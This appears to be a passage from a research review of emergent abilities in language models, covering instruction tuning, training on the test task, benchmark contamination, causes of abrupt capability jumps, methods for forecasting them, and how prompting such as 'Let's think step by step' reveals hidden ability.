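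Lu and colleagues accept that the ability to learn from a prompt improves with model size, so this ability also needs an explanation. A large model that can do a new task after five examples is more capable than a small one that can't, whether or not the task counts as an emergent ability.

### Whether instruction tuning uses the same mechanism

To test the second step, Lu and colleagues compared GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters that got five examples per prompt, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters that got none. They reasoned that if instruction tuning produced a fundamentally new kind of ability, the two models should solve different tasks, but the models differed clearly on only five of 21. Flan-T5-large's results also agreed with those of two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, each more than 200 times its size, on 16 of 22 tasks.

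This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some tasks are easier than others and two models can solve the same easy tasks in different ways. The comparison would also miss most of the benefit of size, because a model that gets 35% right on a test with four options and one that gets 95% right both beat chance.

Lu and colleagues chose Flan-T5-large because examples in the prompt did not improve its scores, which they took to mean that it was too small for in-context learning. This creates a further difficulty, because they then explained its success by the mechanism behind in-context learning. They suggest that tuning teaches a model to convert instructions into the form this mechanism needs, and that a very large model would do this easily, but Flan-T5-large is not very large. They left the details to future work.

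Three of the same researchers carried out a better-controlled follow-up. Bigoulaeva and colleagues instruction-tuned 90 models, all versions of Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B or Llama-2 13B. For the main comparison, they used 20,000 training examples from 37 tasks. To keep pretraining the same, they compared each tuned model with its own base model, giving examples in the prompt only to the base model.

The tuned models' scores across tasks were significantly correlated with those of the base models given examples, and they solved only BIG-Bench tasks that the base models could also solve that way. Changes to the prompts affected both in similar ways. Both did poorly on prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic and got worse when neutral labels such as "Input 1" replaced meaningful ones such as "Premise".

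The follow-up is good evidence that a modest amount of instruction tuning mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, but it can't show what those abilities are. If pretraining had produced a general ability to reason, the tuned and base versions would share it, and their scores would still be correlated. Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models extend existing patterns and do not make "truly novel inference steps". They also did not check whether the test questions were in the pretraining data.

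### Why "not emergent" does not mean safe

Even if the first three steps were right, the fourth would not follow. The harm a model can do depends on what it does when prompted, and people nearly always prompt models with instructions, examples or both. If a model can help plan a cyberattack only after reading five sample plans, an attacker can paste them into the prompt. The resulting harm is the same whether or not in-context learning explains the ability.

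Lu and colleagues reason that in-context learning and the effects of instruction tuning are predictable, and so do not "pose a threat", because both are already visible in smaller models. They treat predictable abilities as harmless. But skill at writing malicious code could improve smoothly with each generation of models and still become dangerous. Predictability helps developers prepare only if they measure the skill and act on the result. Many sudden gains are also harmless, such as the gain in converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

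The experiments also did not measure hazard, since none of the 22 tasks involved deception, cyberattacks or weapons. Lu and colleagues extend their findings to any model that makes up facts or needs carefully worded prompts, including GPT-4, which they did not test. Such faults show that a model is unreliable, but it can still be dangerous to others if its user can try repeatedly and discard the failures.

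More narrowly, the results count against the idea that pretraining a larger model is enough to make it reason and plan well without guidance from a user. They also suggest that users have considerable control over which abilities a model displays. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a model acting on its own, but not about the risk of people deliberately using it to cause harm.

### How far the results apply to models of 2026

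The newest models in these two studies date from 2023, and developers have since made the later stages of training much more intensive. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. On tests of knowledge, base models scored close to the best further-trained models with similar pretraining compute, but they scored far below them on competition mathematics and following instructions.

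The gap on mathematics reflects rapid improvement. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models with 13 billion parameters exceed. Over the period, this score rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

A base model is therefore still a fair guide to how the finished model will do on knowledge tests, but a poor guide to its mathematical ability. Neither the finding that light instruction tuning adds little nor the supposed limit on novel reasoning can be extended to models trained at length on solving problems. The gap between the base and finished models doesn't by itself show whether the later training creates mathematical ability or brings it out, but a safety assessment of a released model has to cover that ability either way.

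The base-model test has also become harder to interpret. Since late 2023, several developers have put instructions or material resembling test questions into the pretraining data, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Such a model has already been trained to follow instructions, so testing it without examples no longer isolates the effect of predicting ordinary text.

### Training on the test task

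Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this practice "training on the test task". It means preparing a model for a type of task, such as multiple-choice questions, without necessarily using any of the test questions. They don't regard it as cheating, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban this, and other athletes took it up. Their remedy for language models is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores.

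They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Every prompt contained five examples, so these are few-shot results. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

$$A = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta\,n$$

where *A* is accuracy, *r* is the chance level and *C* is pretraining compute. Scores stay at chance until log *C* reaches *c*, then rise in a straight line with slope α. The variable *n* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at the same compute.

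That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the lead to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that could be due to chance. The older models improved much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

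Practice also moved the point at which scores start to rise. The researchers measured this on the older models at several stages of fine-tuning:

| Practice examples | MMLU: rise begins (FLOP) | MMLU: straight-line fit (R²) | GSM8K: rise begins (FLOP) | GSM8K: straight-line fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
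| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

On MMLU, practice lowered the compute at which scores begin to rise 23-fold, from that of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of one with 410 million. On GSM8K, it fell 17-fold. Some of the jump remained, but most of the flat stretch before it disappeared, and a forecaster could have seen the trend in much smaller models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes similar experiments on the same benchmarks, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that fine-tuning moved the starting point to smaller scales in those experiments too.

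### Knowledge and the multiple-choice format

The practice questions for MMLU came from other tests and amounted to only 30 million tokens, which is very little for teaching 57 subjects, so the models probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Results from a different test format support this. The usual MMLU prompt lists the options, and the model must pick a letter. In a "cloze" test, the model gets only the question, and a program checks which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. With cloze scoring, MMLU results improved more smoothly with compute, and the newer models had no significant lead.

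The researchers also made the reverse change, from cloze scoring to multiple choice, on two tests that normally use cloze scoring, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). With cloze scoring, neither test showed a jump in scores or a lead for newer models. With multiple choice, scores jumped between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Training on multiple-choice questions removed most of that lead.

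In these cases the jump remained under the Brier score, so scoring, the usual objection, does not explain it. Du and colleagues had found the same for MMLU, though their results made the format seem an unlikely cause. The cloze experiments test the format more directly, because they change it but keep the questions, and they suggest that it accounts for much of the late start on MMLU.

A model can also acquire the two skills at different times in training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model's recall of facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at multiple-choice questions containing a negation after 868,000.

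GSM8K's practice set, by contrast, had 200 million tokens of mathematics, enough to teach methods of solution as well as a format. The fall in its threshold therefore shows that small models can learn the task with suitable data, but not that they could already do it. The original jump on both benchmarks was a real change in behaviour, since the smaller models guessed when given multiple-choice questions, but it was not evidence that knowledge of law or medicine suddenly appears at a certain size.

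Giving older and newer models equal practice does not remove all of the newer models' lead. It reduced the lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, perhaps partly because the practice material suited these tests less well. The study also ends with models from June 2024, before reasoning training became common. Practice data may be expensive or may not exist, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge, and there is certainly none for an ability that nobody has thought of.

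### Leaked test questions

A model may also have trained on the test itself, which is a separate problem because a memorised answer need not reflect any skill. Developers usually look for exact matches between test questions and training text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research in which this check missed paraphrased questions. Questions can also leak through training sets that other people derived from a benchmark.

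If test questions leak into the training data, an ability could seem to emerge as models get larger when the larger models have only memorised more answers. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models, and more when the training data contains many copies. But the paper also cites work in which leaks had almost no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text.

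Its explanation is that memorisation depends on a model's capacity and on how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss. A leaked test of one million tokens would be one part in 300,000 of GPT-3's training data but one part in 36 million of Qwen3's, so memorising it would reduce Qwen3's loss proportionally less. By this reasoning, leaks are a greater concern for large models trained on little text, as many were from 2020 to 2022, than for small models trained on a lot of text.

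Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain why newer models outperformed older ones in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. If the newer models had memorised ARC and HellaSwag, they should also have led in the cloze format, but they did not. They also led by 1.4 points on GPQA, whose developers restrict access to the questions, and that lead fell to 0.2 points after training on other tests.

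Zhang and colleagues checked whether questions from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest had leaked into newer models' training data by predicting models' AIME scores from their scores on an older test, MATH-500. If questions had leaked, models released after the contest should have exceeded their predicted scores by more than earlier models did. Across 90 models, there was a small difference in that direction, but it could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.15). This analysis can rule out a large overall effect, but not a modest one or a leak in a few models.

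Outsiders can rarely check more directly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders can't calculate it without access to that data.

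## How abrupt gains can arise and how well they can be forecast

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring method, so something in the networks or their training must produce them. Experiments, mostly with small models, point to several possible causes: a task may need several skills at once or more layers than a small network has, or training may succeed in some runs and fail in others. Each of these makes forecasting harder. Current methods predict scores on existing tests fairly well once models have begun to improve on them. While every model still scores at chance, they can predict only a short way ahead.

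### Tasks that need several skills at once

Suppose a test asks chemistry questions in German. To answer one, a model must read German, recall the right reaction and balance the equation. If failures on these skills are independent, the success rate is the product of the three rates:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the question | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Recalls the reaction | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
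| Balances the equation | 1% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Gets the answer right | 0.2% | 2.4% | 14% | 74% |

Model 2 is much better than model 1 at all three skills, but on a test of 50 questions it would get about one right and look like another failure. The arithmetic is the same as for an answer of several tokens. But partial credit doesn't help here, because the answer may be a single number. A researcher would have to test the skills separately to see that the weakest one improves four- or fivefold from each model to the next.

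Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed this effect in image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each training picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The generator trained on large red circles and on the three kinds of picture that differ from them in one property, then had to draw the combinations it had never seen. It first learned to draw the combinations one change away from a training picture, and later the small blue triangle, which is two changes away. The ability to draw new combinations appeared suddenly.

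The multiplication is partly built into the measurement, since the researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. That is reasonable, because a picture is wrong if any one of the three is wrong. But the jump occurred during the training of one small model, not between models of different sizes. Okawa and colleagues compare their generator to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and warn against applying the result directly to large models.

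*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives a rough rule for language models, assuming that pieces of text require random combinations of skills. If a model is reasonably good at single skills, a tenfold increase in scale makes it about as good at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase makes it about as good at groups of four. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, so nobody could test them all. The rule also describes combinations in general and can't be used to predict when a particular one will start to work.

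### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some problems need several rounds of this, so a model with too few layers can't solve them, no matter how many parameters each layer has.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied one such problem, which consists of following a chain of references: "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" To answer at once, the network has to link the final c to the equation c = b, then to b = a, and then to a = 3. With one link per layer, a chain of *D* equations would take *D* layers. But different positions can work in parallel. While the question fetches b, the equation b = a can already fetch the 3, so the next layer can join the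 two. Muşat proves that the amount of the chain a position knows can at most triple with each layer, which makes the minimum number of layers

$$t \ge \log_3(2D)$$

One layer can handle at most one step, two layers four steps, three layers 13 steps and four layers 40 steps. The proof assumes that a position can collect information from another only if the two already share some information, and that it then collects everything stored there. The second assumption overstates how much a position collects, so real networks need more layers.

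Muşat calls the result a "very strong counterargument" to the view that emergence is a mirage. Such a hard limit would be a real discontinuity under any metric, but it does little to explain the published thresholds. Even the smallest GPT-3 model had 12 layers, enough under the formula for chains of more than 265,000 steps. Depth could have limited that model only if real networks need far more layers than the minimum. The limit also applies only when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. A model that first writes "b = 3" has a shorter chain left to follow, which may be one reason chain of thought helps small models.

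Having enough layers doesn't guarantee success either. Muşat trained 64 small networks, with one to eight layers, to give only the last value of a three-step chain, and none of them learned it. Another 64, trained to give every value along a five-step chain, did learn, and the later values needed more layers. In a 24-layer network, little happened for 450 passes through the training data. Then attention heads that could follow one step formed abruptly, and later heads built on them to follow the rest of the chain. The easier steps apparently have to be in the training data before the harder ones can be learned. If the same is true of ordinary text, better data could make an ability appear in a smaller model.

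### Solutions that only some training runs find

A number called the random seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can't tell how much its abilities depend on the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs handling the longer numbers well and others failing. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped.

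An invented example shows what this does to a graph. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and three laboratories each train one model per size:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 22% | 43% | 65% | 86% |
| Laboratory A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
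| Laboratory B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Laboratory C | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratories A and B would each report a sharp threshold, but at different model sizes. Laboratory C would report an ability that appears at one size and disappears at a larger one. With these odds, 68% of laboratories would see a single clean jump like A's or B's, even though the average score rises smoothly.

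Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, a continuous metric, and still found two groups, so the clusters are not an effect of exact-match scoring. Each network either could or could not add longer numbers. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute over emergence, because the jumps were real but did not occur at a fixed size.

No run succeeded until the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. At that size, a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly, but successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes. A researcher who did only one run per size would therefore tend to overestimate the minimum size needed.

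Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. The loss on the answers also formed clusters, but the loss on the training text did not.

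This is indirect evidence about large models, since most of each network was the same in all 80 versions. Also, the low-scoring group failed because it did not give valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the groups differed more in mastery of the format than in knowledge. A test of English grammar avoids both problems, because the researchers trained those networks from scratch. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some had consistently learned a wrong rule and scored 0%. A larger model can therefore do worse than a smaller one purely by chance.

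Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia, a public family of language models with ten training runs at each of the sizes they used, which ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned the task at very different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

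To find the cause, these researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of a model saved just after it learned a task and transferred them to a copy saved just before. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy mainly lacked information about where in the text to look.

An artificial task from the same study suggests why such patterns form abruptly. The correct output depends on whether three particular bits of a 16-bit input contain an odd number of 1s. A network that attends to only two of those bits predicts the output no better than one that attends to none, so training provides little guidance until the network attends to all three. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. This experiment and the Pythia tests used small models, and each Pythia test consisted mainly of a single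 prompt. But the result would explain how the average loss can fall smoothly while one skill appears suddenly and at a time that depends on chance.

### Predicting the loss first and the score second

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score has two steps. A researcher trains several small models and fits one curve that relates their training compute *C* to their loss *L*, then another that relates the loss to the score:

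$$L = \gamma + \alpha C^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

The first curve is a scaling law, often fitted to the loss on the benchmark's own answers rather than on general text. The second is an S-shaped curve that starts at the chance level *b*, is halfway up when the loss reaches *L*₀, and is steeper for larger *k*. To forecast a bigger model's performance, researchers put its planned compute into the first equation and the resulting loss into the second.

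The second step causes most of the trouble. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the fit is sensitive to the settings of the fitting procedure. The problem is worst when all the small models are near chance, as in this invented example of a test with four answer options. The two curves differ only in *L*₀, which is 0.85 for curve 1 and 0.75 for curve 2:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score on curve 1 | Score on curve 2 |
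|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.50 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²¹ | 1.21 | 25.9% | 25.3% |
| 10²³ | 0.85 | 59% | 40% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.75 | 79% | 60% |

Even with 1,000 test questions, results from the two small models could not show which curve is right, yet the curves' forecasts for the two large models differ by 19 points. Both curves also assume a perfect forecast of the loss.

Once scores have clearly begun to rise, the same approach can forecast them across a much larger gap in compute. According to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did this for one such ability, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

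The link between loss and score can also depend on which text is used to measure the loss, which is an arbitrary choice. Lourie and colleagues, who found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39% of 46 tasks, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code. Someone using these curves to choose between the two collections could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on the text used to measure loss.

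Two of the same researchers later took a more optimistic view of the first step in *Small-Scale Experiments*, written with two colleagues. They attribute many unreliable scaling laws to poor choices of training settings, such as the learning rate, to which small models are very sensitive. Using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could not recover the scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. With 64 combinations they got a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one, which they checked on a model of 268 million parameters. Forecasting loss this way takes less compute because models that small train quickly, but the researchers still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

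### Better signals than the average loss

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the tokens of someone else's solution well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* bases a forecasting method on this. The method feeds the model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model and records how well the model predicts each next token. A single pass over the solution yields 80 measures. One is how often the correct token is among the model's five most probable ones. Others give extra weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is uncertain.

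Used together, these measures ranked 18 models on six difficult benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36. In a comparison of 25 training datasets, one of the measures correctly identified the better dataset of a pair more than 85% of the time, using models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the final model's compute.

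The researchers also forecast the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The new method's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one set of school science questions its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from the loss. All these forecasts come from a single training run, and the method has not been tested for extrapolation on the harder reasoning benchmarks.

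*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces fixed equations with a small network fitted to 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and a sample of token probabilities, the network predicts the remaining scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. On MMLU, the S-shaped curves had an error of 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always predicting the average score.

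The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves and 50% for random guessing.

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, but developers train models much further before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the best finished models at each level of pretraining compute, aiming for 98% of models to fall below it. Among models from the following three months, the share below the curve was within two percentage points of this target on four of six benchmarks. On hard competition mathematics, newer models beat the curve more often than intended. The test covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so it shows that the relationship is stable for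 a few months but not that it extends to larger models.

So far, forecasts within the later stages of training extend only a short way ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, fits curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model and extrapolates them to step 350.

### Forecasting while every model still fails

Practice on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use this shift to make forecasts when every available model still fails. They measure it for different amounts of practice and work backwards:

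1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining, all of them near chance when prompted with a few examples.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task.
3. For each amount of data *D*, find the pretraining loss *E* at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit the curve $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$ to these points.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should begin to succeed.

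The researchers tried this with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold on all four benchmarks. To find out how early a forecast was possible, they then removed the most advanced copies of the small model and repeated the procedure:

| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead the forecast worked |
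|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 1.9 times |

If the training compute of frontier models keeps growing about fivefold a year, these figures correspond to five to eleven months of warning. That would be useful, but the forecasts are less precise than they may seem, because the researchers counted any error of up to 0.1 in the loss as a success. They estimate that, for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, reducing the loss by 0.15 corresponds to an increase from 70 to 325 billion parameters. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but on GSM8K one attempt failed between two that succeeded, so a developer could not have relied on a single forecast.

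The LLaMA 2 figures come from a trial on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model of the same family to test this on. They also expect fine-tuning to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent, and many dangerous tasks are of that kind.

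### Warning signs inside a network

Researchers can also make forecasts by watching a network's components during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. Induction is the one-step version of Muşat's retrieval problem. One attention head usually has to learn to attend to the previous token before a network can perform induction. Both Muşat and Baherwani et al. found the same kind of head in their experiments.

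Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their seeds. In each, the previous-token head formed first, and induction followed a median of 975 steps later, which was about 15% of the training needed to reach induction. The networks formed this head in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when induction was already appearing.

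Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 wider networks and in 9 of 10 networks trained on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap, so the rule would have failed under those settings. A proportional version, which predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the head forms, passed a further test in all five networks.

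Howe tested the rule for false alarms on networks that could never acquire the ability, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. It gave none. But in a language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring a small improvement in behaviour at the same time as the internal sign removed these errors.

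Howe states that the results do not establish that the method would work on frontier models. Researchers know the precursor of induction, but not those of most abilities that cause concern. A frontier developer trains a large model once and has no comparison runs in which the ability can't form, so it couldn't measure the rate of false alarms. The method would also have to be recalibrated for new training methods. If the proportional rule held for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would sound around day 50, which would leave time to prepare a test but would be too late to help decide whether to start the run.

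### Known tests and unknown capabilities

All the forecasts whose accuracy has been measured concern abilities that somebody had already named. The two-step method requires test questions and their answers, the proxy metrics require worked solutions, fine-tuning requires training examples, and Howe's method requires a known precursor. The learned forecaster comes closest to an exception, because it was just as accurate on 13 tasks left out of its training. But these were existing benchmarks, and the forecaster received the models' early scores on them.

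A developer who fears a particular ability can write a test for it and try these methods. Snell and colleagues cite deception, biological risks and malicious software as reasons to want forecasts, but neither they nor the other researchers forecast any of these. The researchers mainly used tasks in school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and similar subjects. Successful forecasts on those tasks are weak evidence that the methods would work for a long cyberattack, which requires combining many skills.

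The equations have no inputs for an ability that nobody has thought of, and a forecast of the average loss does not show which new skills the next model will have. To show that a method can do more, researchers would have to use it to name an ability that no existing test covers, and later find that ability in a larger model. None of these studies attempted this.

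## Abilities a model has before anyone finds them

People discover some abilities only after a model is finished. They tend to call all of these "unexpected", which can mean four different things: nobody forecast the ability, nobody trained the model for it, nobody tested for it, or someone tested for it in a way that failed to bring it out.

### Four kinds of oversight

Testers can track an ability closely and still fail to predict how fast it will improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It later cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and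 GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend implied.

InstructGPT can reason in several steps, though nobody set out to teach it to. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, checked how OpenAI had put together the fine-tuning data and found no special effort to teach this skill. The model may still have learned it from web text, which is full of worked solutions.

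The same paper mentions an ability that nobody had tested for, solving hard reasoning tasks without examples in the prompt. The researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting earlier in 2022 assumed that such tasks needed examples, and did not report how well the models did without them.

The last kind of oversight is the hardest to notice, because the model has been tested and has a score. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, a large InstructGPT model got 17.7% right when the prompt asked for the answer directly, so it looked barely able to do such problems. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised its score to 78.7%.

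Writing more tests would help with the third oversight but not the fourth, where a suitable test already existed. In that case, testers have to work harder to get the model to do the task. This is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools, further training and more computing time.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice on each question. In the first run, the prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. For a question about someone who has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 10, it might write that three boxes hold 36 pencils and that 36 − 10 = 26. In the second run, the prompt was all of this text plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program took the first number the model wrote next. Without the second run, the program would have had no way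 to identify which number in the reasoning was the answer.

The direct prompts also ended in an answer phrase, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The researchers ran most tasks with two kinds of closing phrase, one that specified the answer format and one that was simply "The answer is". The scores are percentages for the same InstructGPT model with the same parameters:

| Task | Direct, format specified | Step by step, format specified | Direct, "The answer is" | Step by step, "The answer is" |
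|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AddSub (simpler sums) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Whether a coin is still heads up | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
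| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

The sentence helped most on problems that take several steps and did not help on the simpler sums. The gains on the coin and StrategyQA questions are partly illusory. These questions need a yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%, and the scores of around 13% when the model answered directly must be due to answers in the wrong form. With the simpler closing phrase, the gain on StrategyQA disappears and the gain on the coin task falls from 79 points to 34.

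On CommonsenseQA the sentence made scores worse, though the reasoning was often sensible even when the answer was marked wrong. Asked where to find a well-used toy car, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house" when the expected answer was "child's room". At other times it chose several options at once. Testers have to try more than one technique, because a technique that brings out one ability can hide another.

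The researchers tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith to check that the content of the sentence mattered. Sentences that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. Irrelevant or misleading ones, such as "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel.", scored 18.8% or lower. A tester who tried only "The answer is after the proof", one of the sentences that encouraged reasoning, would have measured little more than half the accuracy that the best sentence produced.

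The study covered 17 models with between 0.3 and 540 billion parameters. With direct prompts, scores on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly rose with size. They rose steeply with the added sentence in the GPT-3, InstructGPT and PaLM families, although it did little for the small models. The original GPT-3 was about two years old by then. Reynolds and McDonell had published a similar sentence in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but only for one simple kind of problem, and they did not measure its effect. Kojima and colleagues tested that sentence and measured 72.2% accuracy on MultiArith.

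### Why a score is a lower bound

A tester can try only some of the possible ways to get a model to do a task. If *S*(*m*) is the model's true success rate with method *m*, then

$$\max_{m\,\in\,\text{tried}} S(m)\;\le\;\max_{m\,\in\,\text{possible}} S(m)$$

Trying another method can raise a model's best known score but never lower it, and nobody can try every method. The largest PaLM model scored 12.5% on GSM8K with a direct prompt and 43.0% with the sentence "Let's think step by step" added. It scored 70.1% when it solved each problem several times and the researchers took the most common answer. All three figures are correct, but neither of the first two showed how much higher the next would be.

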